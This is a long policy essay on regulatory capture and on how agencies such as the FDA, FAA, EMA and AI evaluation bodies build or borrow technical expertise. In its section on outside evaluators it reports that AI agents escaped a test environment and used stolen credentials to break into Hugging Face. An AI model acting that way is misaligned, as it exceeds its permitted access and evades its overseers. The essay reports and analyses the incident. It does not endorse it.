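Critics expect these problems to be worse in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, firms know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Even officials who understand the technology may not know how companies use it, and only the companies can tell them. Because the companies' expertise is hard to separate from their self-interest, they may recommend their internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that they already follow them and that smaller rivals will find it difficult to do so.

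The article's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure, and relied partly on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders. The article accepts that the act gave users new rights, and doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. It also doesn't recommend keeping regulators apart from industry. It says governments shouldn't shun industry's input, and favors leaving most questions about AI to the courts and existing law.

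An official may also lose more by criticising a firm when few firms could hire her. Suppose she expects a move to industry to bring her an extra £400,000 over her career, and that any firm she embarrasses will never hire her. If forty firms are equally likely to be her next employer, a harsh report on one of them costs her £10,000 in expected pay. If there are only four, it costs her £100,000. The other three might admire her rigour, as Che's argument suggests, but they might also worry about what she would find at their own offices. De Chiara and Schwarz also expect unspoken promises to be credible in conditions like these, where a small group of employers deals with the same agency year after year.

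A recruit who keeps valuable shares in her old company has a stronger incentive to go easy on it, even if she doesn't want her old job back. If she holds £1 million of shares and a damaging test result would cut the price by 5 percent, reporting it would cost her £50,000. The company also has more at stake as its value rises, and in Laffont and Tirole's model a larger stake makes capture more expensive to prevent. Kwak says the rapid rise in bankers' pay widened the gap in status between banks and their regulators. If the gap between AI companies and governments widens in the same way, officials may find it harder to trust their own judgement when the companies' researchers disagree with them.

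But Laffont and Tirole point out that limits on regulators' later employment do more harm where an industry's expertise is scarce, because fewer qualified people will accept the public job.

### Whether separation leaves an agency ignorant

Before 2008 the banking agencies had plenty of contact with the industry, including staff who worked inside the largest banks, and still misjudged the risks. This is one answer to defenders of exchange, who say that an agency without industry experience won't understand what it regulates. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. A vice chair of the Fed and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly. The Fed heard the warning and kept its policy the same, so a lack of information wasn't the whole problem.

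De Chiara and Schwarz find that an agency may sometimes prefer experts who are less able to uncover the truth, because a firm has less reason to court an official who is unlikely to find anything.

The critics' better answer is that relying on firms for information is itself a form of capture. Kwak cites the law professor Wendy Wagner, who describes how interest groups can swamp an agency with complex material it is legally required to consider. Another legal scholar, Nicholas Bagley, notes that an agency acting in good faith can become part of a "capture dynamic" if it depends on firms' information and can't examine it sceptically. Such an agency may write the rules the firms want even if none of its staff has ever worked in the industry.

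This argument can also count against separation. An agency that refuses to hire from industry, and has nobody else who can check a company's claims, is captured in this sense. Separation may also limit what the agency learns from companies, since research that Kwak cites suggests that an agency can learn more from a firm's behaviour when their preferences are more similar. Separation therefore protects an agency's independence only if the agency can find people elsewhere who understand the technology well enough to tell when a company is wrong.

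## The case for building expertise inside the agency

An agency that doesn't want to rely on the industry's experts can develop its own. Supporters of this approach think people stay current mainly by doing technical work, because skills fade without practice. They therefore want the agency to do difficult analysis itself and to offer careers that skilled people will stay for.

The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. For decades its scientists and doctors have checked companies' research in detail. The agency's staff losses since 2025 also show how quickly a government can lose such expertise.

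### What a drug reviewer does

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA the results of its laboratory studies, animal tests and human trials, along with details of how it will make the drug. A team of reviewers divides up the work. Doctors weigh the drug's benefits against its harms, statisticians check the trial results, toxicologists look for signs of poisoning in the animal tests, and chemists examine the manufacturing process. Inspectors may visit the factory or the hospitals that ran the trials. The FDA can also consult a committee of outside experts, but it makes the decision itself.

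A drug company submits data on individual patients as well as its own summary, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the analysis. Suppose a company gives its drug to 500 patients and a placebo to another 500. It reports that 60 percent of those who finished the trial on the drug improved, against 50 percent on the placebo. But 100 patients dropped out of the drug group and only 20 out of the placebo group, so 240 people improved in each. If the reviewer counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the improvement rate is 48 percent in both groups.

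An agency reviewer assessing a drug trial has to judge whether to count patients who dropped out as treatment failures. Patients who left because the drug made them ill probably belong in the count, while those who moved to another city perhaps don't. She has to go through the records, understand the disease and try several reasonable methods to see whether the result holds up. This work requires much the same skills as the company's statisticians use. When companies adopt a new trial design, she has to learn how to analyse it, because the next application may use it.

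Reviewers also learn things that nobody in industry knows, because they see confidential applications from competing firms, including failed trials that the firms never published. Someone who has reviewed ten drugs for the same disease may understand their common risks better than a scientist who has spent a career developing one of them. An agency that does this work produces some of the field's current knowledge itself, although defenders of exchange tend to assume that companies hold most of it.

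Reviewing applications maintains only the skills it requires. A reviewer can spend years analysing gene therapy trials without making a gene therapy. The FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, partly addresses this by having some scientists split their time between reviewing and doing their own laboratory research. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a research programme for similar reasons.

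### Why officials take the trouble to learn

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces much of the FDA's authority to its reputation for scientific expertise and for protecting the public. In 1960 a new medical reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the company hadn't shown that it was safe. She kept asking for better evidence despite repeated pressure from the company. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey became a national hero, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective, which gave the FDA's scientists much more to judge. In Carpenter's account, doctors, companies and politicians deferred to an agency with this reputation, and its staff had a strong reason to protect it.

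The FDA's expertise thus gave it more power to decide. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) studied the reverse effect, in which the power to decide gives officials a reason to become experts. In their model, "zealots" care about the results of policy and "slackers" care only about pay. Each official chooses early on whether to learn her subject in depth. Learning takes effort and brings no extra pay, and later in her career she could earn more elsewhere. A legislature decides how much discretion to give her.

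Suppose a reviewer cares about getting safe drugs to patients, and values the effort of mastering gene therapy at $30,000. Using that knowledge in real decisions would be worth $20,000 to her in each half of her career, but she would give up $5,000 in pay by staying for the second half. If her job is secure, she gains $35,000 in all, so the effort is worthwhile. If she has only an even chance of keeping the job for the second half, that half is worth $7,500 to her instead of $15,000. The total falls to $27,500, so she doesn't make the effort. Even in a secure job, she wouldn't make it if politicians made every decision for her, because she couldn't use what she had learned.

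Slackers never acquire expertise, and they leave for better pay. The legislature gives no discretion to officials without expertise, because they know no more than it does. Gailmard and Patty therefore find only two kinds of agency. In one, which they compare to the "regime of clerkship" in Carpenter's earlier work, officials follow instructions and soon leave. In the other, committed officials become experts, stay, and steer policy somewhat towards their own preferences. The model rules out an agency of experts with no agenda of their own. This fits Kwak's suggestion that strong views among staff help keep the Environmental Protection Agency independent, but it also means that elected politicians must give up some control to get expertise.

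The argument applies to knowledge that loses at least some of its value when an official leaves, such as mastery of an agency's records and procedures. People have other reasons to learn statistics, because many employers will pay for it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) conclude from a related model that the right pay and promotion rules differ greatly depending on whether an agency's expertise is valuable in the private sector. Drug companies want many of FDA reviewers' skills, so the agency can't rely on secure jobs and interesting decisions alone. Gailmard and Patty also find that better public pay makes experts more likely to stay.

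### How the FDA pays for its reviewers

Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work. The agency had long backlogs before Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992. The American Action Forum, a think tank, explains that companies pay fees under the act and the FDA commits to performance goals in return. A company pays when it applies, whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and pays annual fees for drugs it already sells. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025. By law the fees add to public funding and can't replace it. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and each time the FDA writes a letter setting out its commitments, including plans to recruit and train specialist reviewers.

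In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. The Chamber lobbies for business, and it compares an average with a median, but reviews have become much faster.

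Fees gave the FDA money for more reviewers, but civil service rules still limited what it could pay each one. Citeline's *Show Me The Money* reported that Janet Woodcock, as head of the drugs centre, once had 600 vacancies to fill and complained of having to talk people into "a couple hundred thousand dollar pay cut". The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 let the FDA appoint scientists and other technical staff without the usual competitive process and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000.

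Eastern Research Group's *PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025) found that these powers had helped. The FDA used them to hire most of its new fee-funded staff in fiscal 2023 and 2024, and its personnel staff reported that they were faster than ordinary hiring. Only 4.6 percent of staff a year were leaving the drugs centre and 5.4 percent the biologics centre. Staff said that belief in the agency's mission influenced their decision to stay. Slides for FDA's *Public Meeting on the PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025) described its retention as "substantially higher than industry". But companies still paid more, and staff estimated that hiring someone took between 5 and 18 months, during which some good candidates gave up. The FDA commissioned the assessment, which covers the period up to January 2025. The assessment measured whether people stayed,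 and a low departure rate doesn't prove that their knowledge was up to date.

### Higher pay at the financial regulators

Financial regulators have a longer record of special pay. Most white-collar federal employees are paid on a common scale called the General Schedule. Congress let several banking agencies set their own pay in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and gave the SEC the same freedom in 2002. The agencies are supposed to keep their pay comparable so that they don't outbid each other for the same people.

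The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. In 2000, the SEC lost 15 percent of its lawyers, accountants and examiners, more than twice the rate for similar jobs across the government. After the SEC raised pay in 2002, its annual turnover stayed below 10 percent for years.

Higher pay probably helped, but turnover had already fallen to 9 percent in 2001, before the increase, when the dot-com boom had ended and private employers had fewer jobs to offer. Lucca and his co-authors found that new bank regulators were leaving sooner by the late 2000s than in 1988, even though federal banking agencies had gained the freedom to set their own pay in between. Even more regulators might have left without that change.

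Pay also can't make up for bad management. In 2013 the GAO reported that SEC staff had low morale, distrusted managers, and described the agency's culture as hierarchical and risk-averse. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, a well-paid official at such an agency may have a secure job but too little discretion to make learning worthwhile.

### The cuts since 2025

The Trump administration froze federal hiring in January 2025. In April the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced cuts that included about 3,500 FDA employees, according to RAPS, a professional body for drug and device regulation specialists. Others retired early or accepted offers to resign. The table uses FDA's *Net Hiring Data* to show staff numbers at the two centres that review drugs and biologics.

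| End of | Drugs centre | Biologics centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 6,044 | 1,373 | 7,417 |
| December 2024 | 6,058 | 1,420 | 7,478 |
| September 2025 | 4,951 | 1,149 | 6,100 |
| December 2025 | 4,888 | 1,122 | 6,010 |

The two centres lost almost 20 percent of their staff in 2025. Some of those who left were administrators, but *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (Gingery, 2026) reported a similar loss among review staff. In the year to September 2025, 1,219 people left the drugs centre and 126 joined it. In the previous year, 287 left and 546 joined.

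Fee money and special hiring powers did little to help the FDA recruit during a hiring freeze. The agency had promised industry 44 fee-funded hires for fiscal 2025 but made only 17, none of them after March, according to FDA's *PDUFA and BsUFA Quarterly Hiring Updates*. By December 2025 it had made none of the 15 hires it had promised for fiscal 2026. The agency got permission to hire more than 1,050 people despite the freeze, but only about 15 percent of those positions were for the two review centres.

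The FDA's drugs centre kept hiring in early 2026, but more people left than joined (Pink Sheet, *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). By July the whole agency had lost more than 3,000 employees and planned to fill 2,200 posts (Beasley, *Biotech experts want FDA drug reviews based on science, not politics*). It still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the effect on companies. Its leaders kept changing too. The drugs centre had six heads between January 2025 and July 2026, and in December the FDA was again under an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

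So far the FDA has kept up its pace of approvals. Robert Califf, who ran the agency under Presidents Obama and Biden, writes in *Federal Service* (2026) that it is mostly meeting its fee deadlines. He sees less visible damage in the advice companies get from experienced staff during drug development, which has declined, and in the smaller number of people available to inspect factories and monitor drugs already on sale. Leaders of eight companies and institutions described the same problem in BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) and said that it hit small biotech firms hardest. Industry has an interest in fast, helpful reviewers, but its complaint matches Califf's.

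Approval figures may also be slow to show a loss of expertise, because the remaining reviewers can put deadlines first and drop other work. They might stop training new colleagues, for example, which would do little harm this year but a lot in ten years.

The cuts may also have changed what people expect from an FDA career. Califf says most of those dismissed had accepted lower pay for federal service, presumably in return for greater job security. In October 2026 some staff feared that a new performance assessment would lead to more layoffs, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If Gailmard and Patty are right, the remaining staff now have less reason to spend years learning a difficult subject, and the agency can't undo this just by filling its vacancies.

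Some conservatives doubt that expertise needs this much protection from politics. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points to the Steamboat Inspection Service, which politicians expected an expert to run even while they packed the Post Office with loyalists. But that example is about the choice of a leader, and it doesn't show that junior inspectors would keep their jobs after an election.

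### The reviewers' AI assistant

In June 2025, soon after the first layoffs, the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. It can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for analysing data. The agency said in December 2025 that more than 70 percent of its staff had used it, but that figure doesn't measure whether Elsa made their reviews faster or better. In its first weeks, some employees told CNN that it had invented studies, though AI models have improved greatly since then.

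Progress since then has depended on who is in charge. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

Supporters of in-house expertise think the assistant's effect on reviewers' skills depends on which tasks it takes over. Reviewers have more time for analysis if it formats tables and searches old files. But if it does the analysis and they only approve the result, they lose the practice that kept them current and may eventually be unable to tell when it is wrong. Agencies are most tempted to hand over the analysis when they have just lost a fifth of their reviewers.

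### Dependence on the industry's money

The FDA negotiates the terms of its fees with the companies that pay them. In December 2025, eight of its officials met six industry representatives, some from individual drug companies (FDA minutes, 2025). The FDA proposed that its fees shouldn't rise to pay for extra posts until it had replaced the review staff it had lost. It also offered to drop a fee adjustment for hiring and retention. Industry objected that the agency would still collect more than it needed. At another negotiating meeting, industry asked why spending on fee-funded payroll had risen in a year of staff cuts (Eglovitch, 2026, *PDUFA VIII*).

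Public groups have less influence. Some asked to join the negotiations, and the FDA replied that the law determined its approach. The agency was also in a weak position because the 2025 layoffs had removed most of its fee negotiators, as BioSpace's *FDA’s User Fee Negotiation Teams Gutted by Layoffs* reported. Congress must still approve the deal for 2028 to 2032, which *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) calls shorter, cheaper and "lighter on hiring" than its predecessors.

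Companies pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves their drug, so it gives reviewers no personal reason to approve one. But the FDA accepts deadlines in return for the money, and those deadlines put pressure on reviewers. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. If they are right, an agency can employ excellent reviewers and still lose some of the benefit by rushing them.

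Relying on public money carries its own risk. The government cut the FDA's staff in 2025, and the head of the main biotech trade group called the cuts a "wrecking ball". Companies want enough reviewers to handle their applications quickly, but they have less reason to pay for inspections and for monitoring drugs already on sale, which Califf says were badly underfunded even before the cuts. A fee that the legislature sets without bargaining with industry, and that an agency can spend on any part of its work, would reduce that reliance, though it wouldn't have protected the FDA from a hiring freeze.

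### Long careers and old methods

An agency that keeps its experts for thirty years may also keep using their old methods. Gailmard and Patty accept that expertise and rigidity can go together, because an agency of experts may look from outside like one that promotes people only for years of service. A reviewer who built her career on one kind of trial may insist on it even when a newer design would answer the question sooner, especially if habits learned early tend to last. The FDA's concern for its reputation also makes it more cautious, because the public will remember a harmful drug it approved, but few people will hear about a good one it delayed.

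Experience can also make staff more flexible. An expert quoted by PharmaVoice in 2026 said that the veteran managers who took early retirement were the ones with the expertise to find a way forward for an application that didn't follow an earlier pattern. Less experienced staff may stick to the rules because they can't tell which ones they can safely relax.

Technical work keeps people's skills in practice more reliably than it keeps them current, since people can use an outdated method for years. FDA reviewers are partly protected from this because companies choose the trial designs, and each application may contain something new. A body that designs its own tests, as AI evaluators often do, can keep running the same ones long after the technology has changed. To avoid this, it would need to examine developers' tests as well, or give its staff time for research that could show that its methods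 are outdated.

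## The case for using outside experts and auditors

An assessment of one advanced AI model might need a virologist, a chemist, a statistician and a specialist in breaking into computer networks. An agency that employed all four would have little work for some of them between tests, and testing the next model might require expertise that none of them had. Supporters of outside expertise therefore want public bodies to set safety standards and outsiders to test products against them. The outsiders stay current through their ordinary jobs in universities, hospitals and companies, so the agency doesn't have to keep them in practice.

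Even large agencies depend on outside help. In 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to certify aircraft without relying on manufacturers' staff.

### Expert panels

The FDA's advisory committees, made up mostly of academics and practising doctors, meet for a day or two to discuss a difficult application in public and usually vote on it. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against its committees about 22 percent of the time between 2008 and 2015, usually by being stricter. It was more lenient with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, none of the 11 committee members would accept the company's more favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members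 resigned. Whether or not that decision was right, the FDA can disagree with its advisers because its own reviewers have examined the same data.

People who know a disease well have often worked for companies that sell treatments for it. US law bars advisory committee members from matters that affect their own finances, unless the agency grants a waiver because its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. In 2007 Congress required the FDA to grant fewer waivers each year, but it dropped that requirement in 2012 after complaints that committee seats were staying empty.

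Some financial ties appear to affect experts' votes more than others. The health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval voted in its favour about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias, so a rule excluding everyone with a tie would have removed many experts whose votes were not a concern.

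An agency can also get the advice it wants by choosing the advisers. In 2025 the FDA held panels outside its advisory committee system, without the usual conflict-of-interest checks, on hormone treatment for menopause and on antidepressants in pregnancy. Most speakers on the hormone panel already wanted weaker warnings on the treatment, and in November the government announced it would remove the most prominent ones.

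The European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies on outsiders even more. It has roughly 900 staff and draws on several thousand experts. Most of them come from national medicines authorities, whose teams assess each application for the EMA. For hard cases, its main scientific committee can also consult specialists, such as hospital doctors who treat the disease.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lost a court case over its choice of outside experts. D & A Pharma, a French company, wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA's committee recommended refusal, and the company asked it to reconsider. The committee then consulted a group of experts that included the principal investigator for a rival treatment, and again recommended refusal. The European Commission refused the application in 2020, but the EU Court of Justice annulled that refusal in March 2024. The company didn't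 have to prove that the expert had swayed anyone, because EU law requires a procedure that leaves no legitimate doubt about bias. The court also found that it was no defence for the EMA to have followed its own conflict policy, which allowed the expert to take part.

Within days, the ruling led the EMA to postpone a hearing on lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, so that it could convene a new expert group. The agency later tightened its policy. But in a narrow field, only a few doctors may have run trials, and most of those trials will have tested a company's product. Excluding these doctors protects the decision in court but leaves the agency with advisers who know less about the subject.

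The EU's AI Act creates a similar scientific panel of up to 60 experts. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk from a model, and the office can appoint panel members to evaluate the model and can demand its source code on their behalf. Christoph warns that the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models is even smaller than the office's staff.

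It may be hard to find 60 people who know these models well and have no links to the companies that make them. Many academics who study the models have worked at an AI company, taken its research money or used computing power it donated. EU law also requires the AI Office to act impartially, so a company facing a fine could use the D & A Pharma argument against an evaluator who had worked with one of its rivals.

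### Checks by the manufacturer's own staff

US aviation certification relies on people who work for the company that makes the aircraft. For decades the FAA appointed senior engineers at manufacturers to approve parts of a design on its behalf, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that took full effect in 2009, Boeing selected these engineers itself and they reported to Boeing managers, while the FAA supervised the organisation as a whole. During the 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them.

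An engineer who has spent twenty years on Boeing's flight controls knows them better than a government inspector could, and the arrangement had a good record. US airlines went more than nine years, from 2009 to 2018, without a passenger dying in an accident. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, when two kinds of measurement showed it was needed, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing described this version in the safety assessment it gave to the FAA's engineers.

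In early 2016, test flights also showed a handling problem at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to deal with it. The software could now move the tail 2.5 degrees at a time, repeatedly, based on one sensor's reading. Boeing didn't give the FAA's engineers a revised assessment. At about the same time, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked a different FAA office to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The office agreed without knowing how much more powerful the software had become.

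Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption, a fault was less than catastrophic and a single sensor was acceptable. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew this and didn't report it to the agency.

Meanwhile, the FAA was handing more of the certification work to Boeing. It at first kept 59 of the 87 certification plans for its own staff, but by November 2016 it had delegated all but eight. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed, but it let the planes keep flying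 while Boeing worked on a solution. In March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS again, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In 2019, a team of aviation authorities from several countries reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. An agency is supposed to have its own engineers review the new and dangerous parts of a design and delegate the routine ones. The FAA had to understand MCAS to make that choice well, but it had learned about MCAS mainly from Boeing.

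Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that it had misled the FAA, and defenders of delegation could argue that a larger government team might have believed the same documents. But delegation also made it harder for Boeing's engineers to speak up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but limited it. The FAA now approves these employees individually, companies may not interfere with their work, and the agency may not delegate review of new safety-critical features until it understands them.

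### Licensing private regulators

A private regulator could pay its staff more than a government can, and they would not work for the manufacturer. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a market for private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to choose one but could switch, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce new methods of regulation, some of them using AI.

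Governments can judge private regulators by their results without understanding their methods, but only if accidents are common enough to compare. Suppose the clients of a good regulator have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and those of a lax one have a 5 percent chance. After three years, the good regulator has a 97 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 86 percent chance. A government that looked only at accidents would probably renew both licences.

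Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each client once a year. A certified company would gain protection from lawsuits over harm users cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

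Ball opposes a government regulator because he thinks agencies are slow to adopt new technology, legislatures underfund them, and companies won't share secrets with a body that might use the information against them. He also worries that lawyers, doctors and other groups outside the AI industry might lobby a single powerful regulator to protect their jobs from AI. His case doesn't depend on recruitment problems, and he accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff.

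If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Bond issuers, for example, choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and many people blame this for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 crisis. Ball would have the commission revoke the licence of a negligent regulator, and all of its clients would then lose their legal protection. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But if one regulator certified most of the leading AI companies, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once.

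Private regulators would also have to recruit partly from AI companies, and Ball expects some of their staff to have a financial interest in those companies. He suggests requiring those staff to sell their shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off the regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. Public agencies, which face the same dilemma, take much the same precautions.

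Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a single body instead of a market. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) calls for a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing would become compulsory once the tests had proved reliable. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

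Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money so that the body can afford leading researchers and enough computing power for large tests. The body would replace outdated tests perhaps every three months. At first it would consult the companies when developing new tests, but Hassabis thinks it should eventually write its own and keep them secret, because a model can score well on a familiar test without being any safer.

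Business analysts were divided about the plan, according to *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service. One said that companies have to put their shareholders first, so only an outside regulator could protect the public. Another expected the members to dominate the working groups and write standards that suited them, though he still preferred imperfect standards soon to perfect ones late. Member influence is a greater concern in AI than in finance. FINRA has thousands of member firms and could withstand opposition from any one of them, but if six AI companies funded a standards body equally, each would supply a sixth of its budget.

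A third analyst favoured the plan but thought the nuclear industry offered a better example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other plants. These reviewers have current expertise because they run reactors themselves. They also have a reason to be strict, since a disaster at one plant could close all the others. AI companies might share that fear, but they compete directly for customers, and few would let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. The nuclear industry also has a public regulator with its own inspectors at every plant.

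### How AI evaluation bodies use outsiders

CAISSI, the US testing centre, used a private company to build a test that the centre might have struggled to write alone. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale AI, which builds tests and supplies data for AI models, provided staff and experience in writing evaluations, while the government provided knowledge of the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

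Scale tested about 30 advanced models on DualChem, and the best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway, which is useful for a government to know. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company had kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them in advance.

The partnership divides the work as supporters of outside expertise recommend, since the government chooses which danger to test for and decides what to do about the results. But Scale would like to build more such tests, and its other customers have included AI developers. In 2025 Meta, whose models CAISSI might want to examine, bought 49 percent of Scale. These interests don't make the questions bad, but CAISSI would need its own chemists to judge their quality.

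Some outside evaluators work inside the companies they evaluate. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from another research group worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after the first data was too limited.

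OpenAI could also remove material from the published version. METR states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Few government bodies could have sent three people with the right skills into a company at such short notice. But the investigators had no power to demand anything, so their findings depended on what OpenAI chose to show them.

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. The auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise is voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for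 finishing their work.

The order of the deadlines also makes the job harder. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after hiring their auditors, to set internal minimum standards for their safety controls. An AI auditor who starts work in January may have no standard to apply, and may later have only one that the client wrote, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote.

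### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company didn't say publicly what information was involved.

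Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident or had recently finished, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

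The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, since a careless message could reveal how to copy or attack a model.

The dispute matters to outside evaluators because they depend on employees like Korbak. An evaluator who arrives for six days doesn't know which records the company keeps, which of them are incomplete, or which experiment a team ran last month and dropped, but an employee can tell her what to request. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, they will pass every question to a lawyer, and the evaluator will get accurate answers to her questions without learning what else she should ask.

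### Judging the experts

Under every arrangement of this kind, the agency itself must still decide whether the outsiders are any good. Ball's commission would have to assess whether an applicant was technically capable of certifying AI companies and, later, whether it had been negligent. A commission without technical staff might judge by reputation, or ask the AI companies, which would know the answer but have an interest in it.

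An agency could supervise an outside auditor with perhaps a fifth of the auditor's staff by rechecking a random sample of its work. Suppose an auditor approves 100 of a company's safety claims, and 10 of them are wrong. If the agency rechecks 20 claims, it has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. If it rechecks only five, the chance is about 42 percent. The agency's staff would have to be as skilled as the auditor's, though, because rechecking more claims doesn't help if they can't recognise a wrong one.

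Such checks also cover only what the auditor examines. The FAA could have randomly sampled documents from Boeing's MCAS file and found each one consistent with the software version the agency had reviewed. To discover the danger, the agency needed someone who knew enough about flight controls to ask whether the design had changed.

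## How fast technical expertise goes out of date

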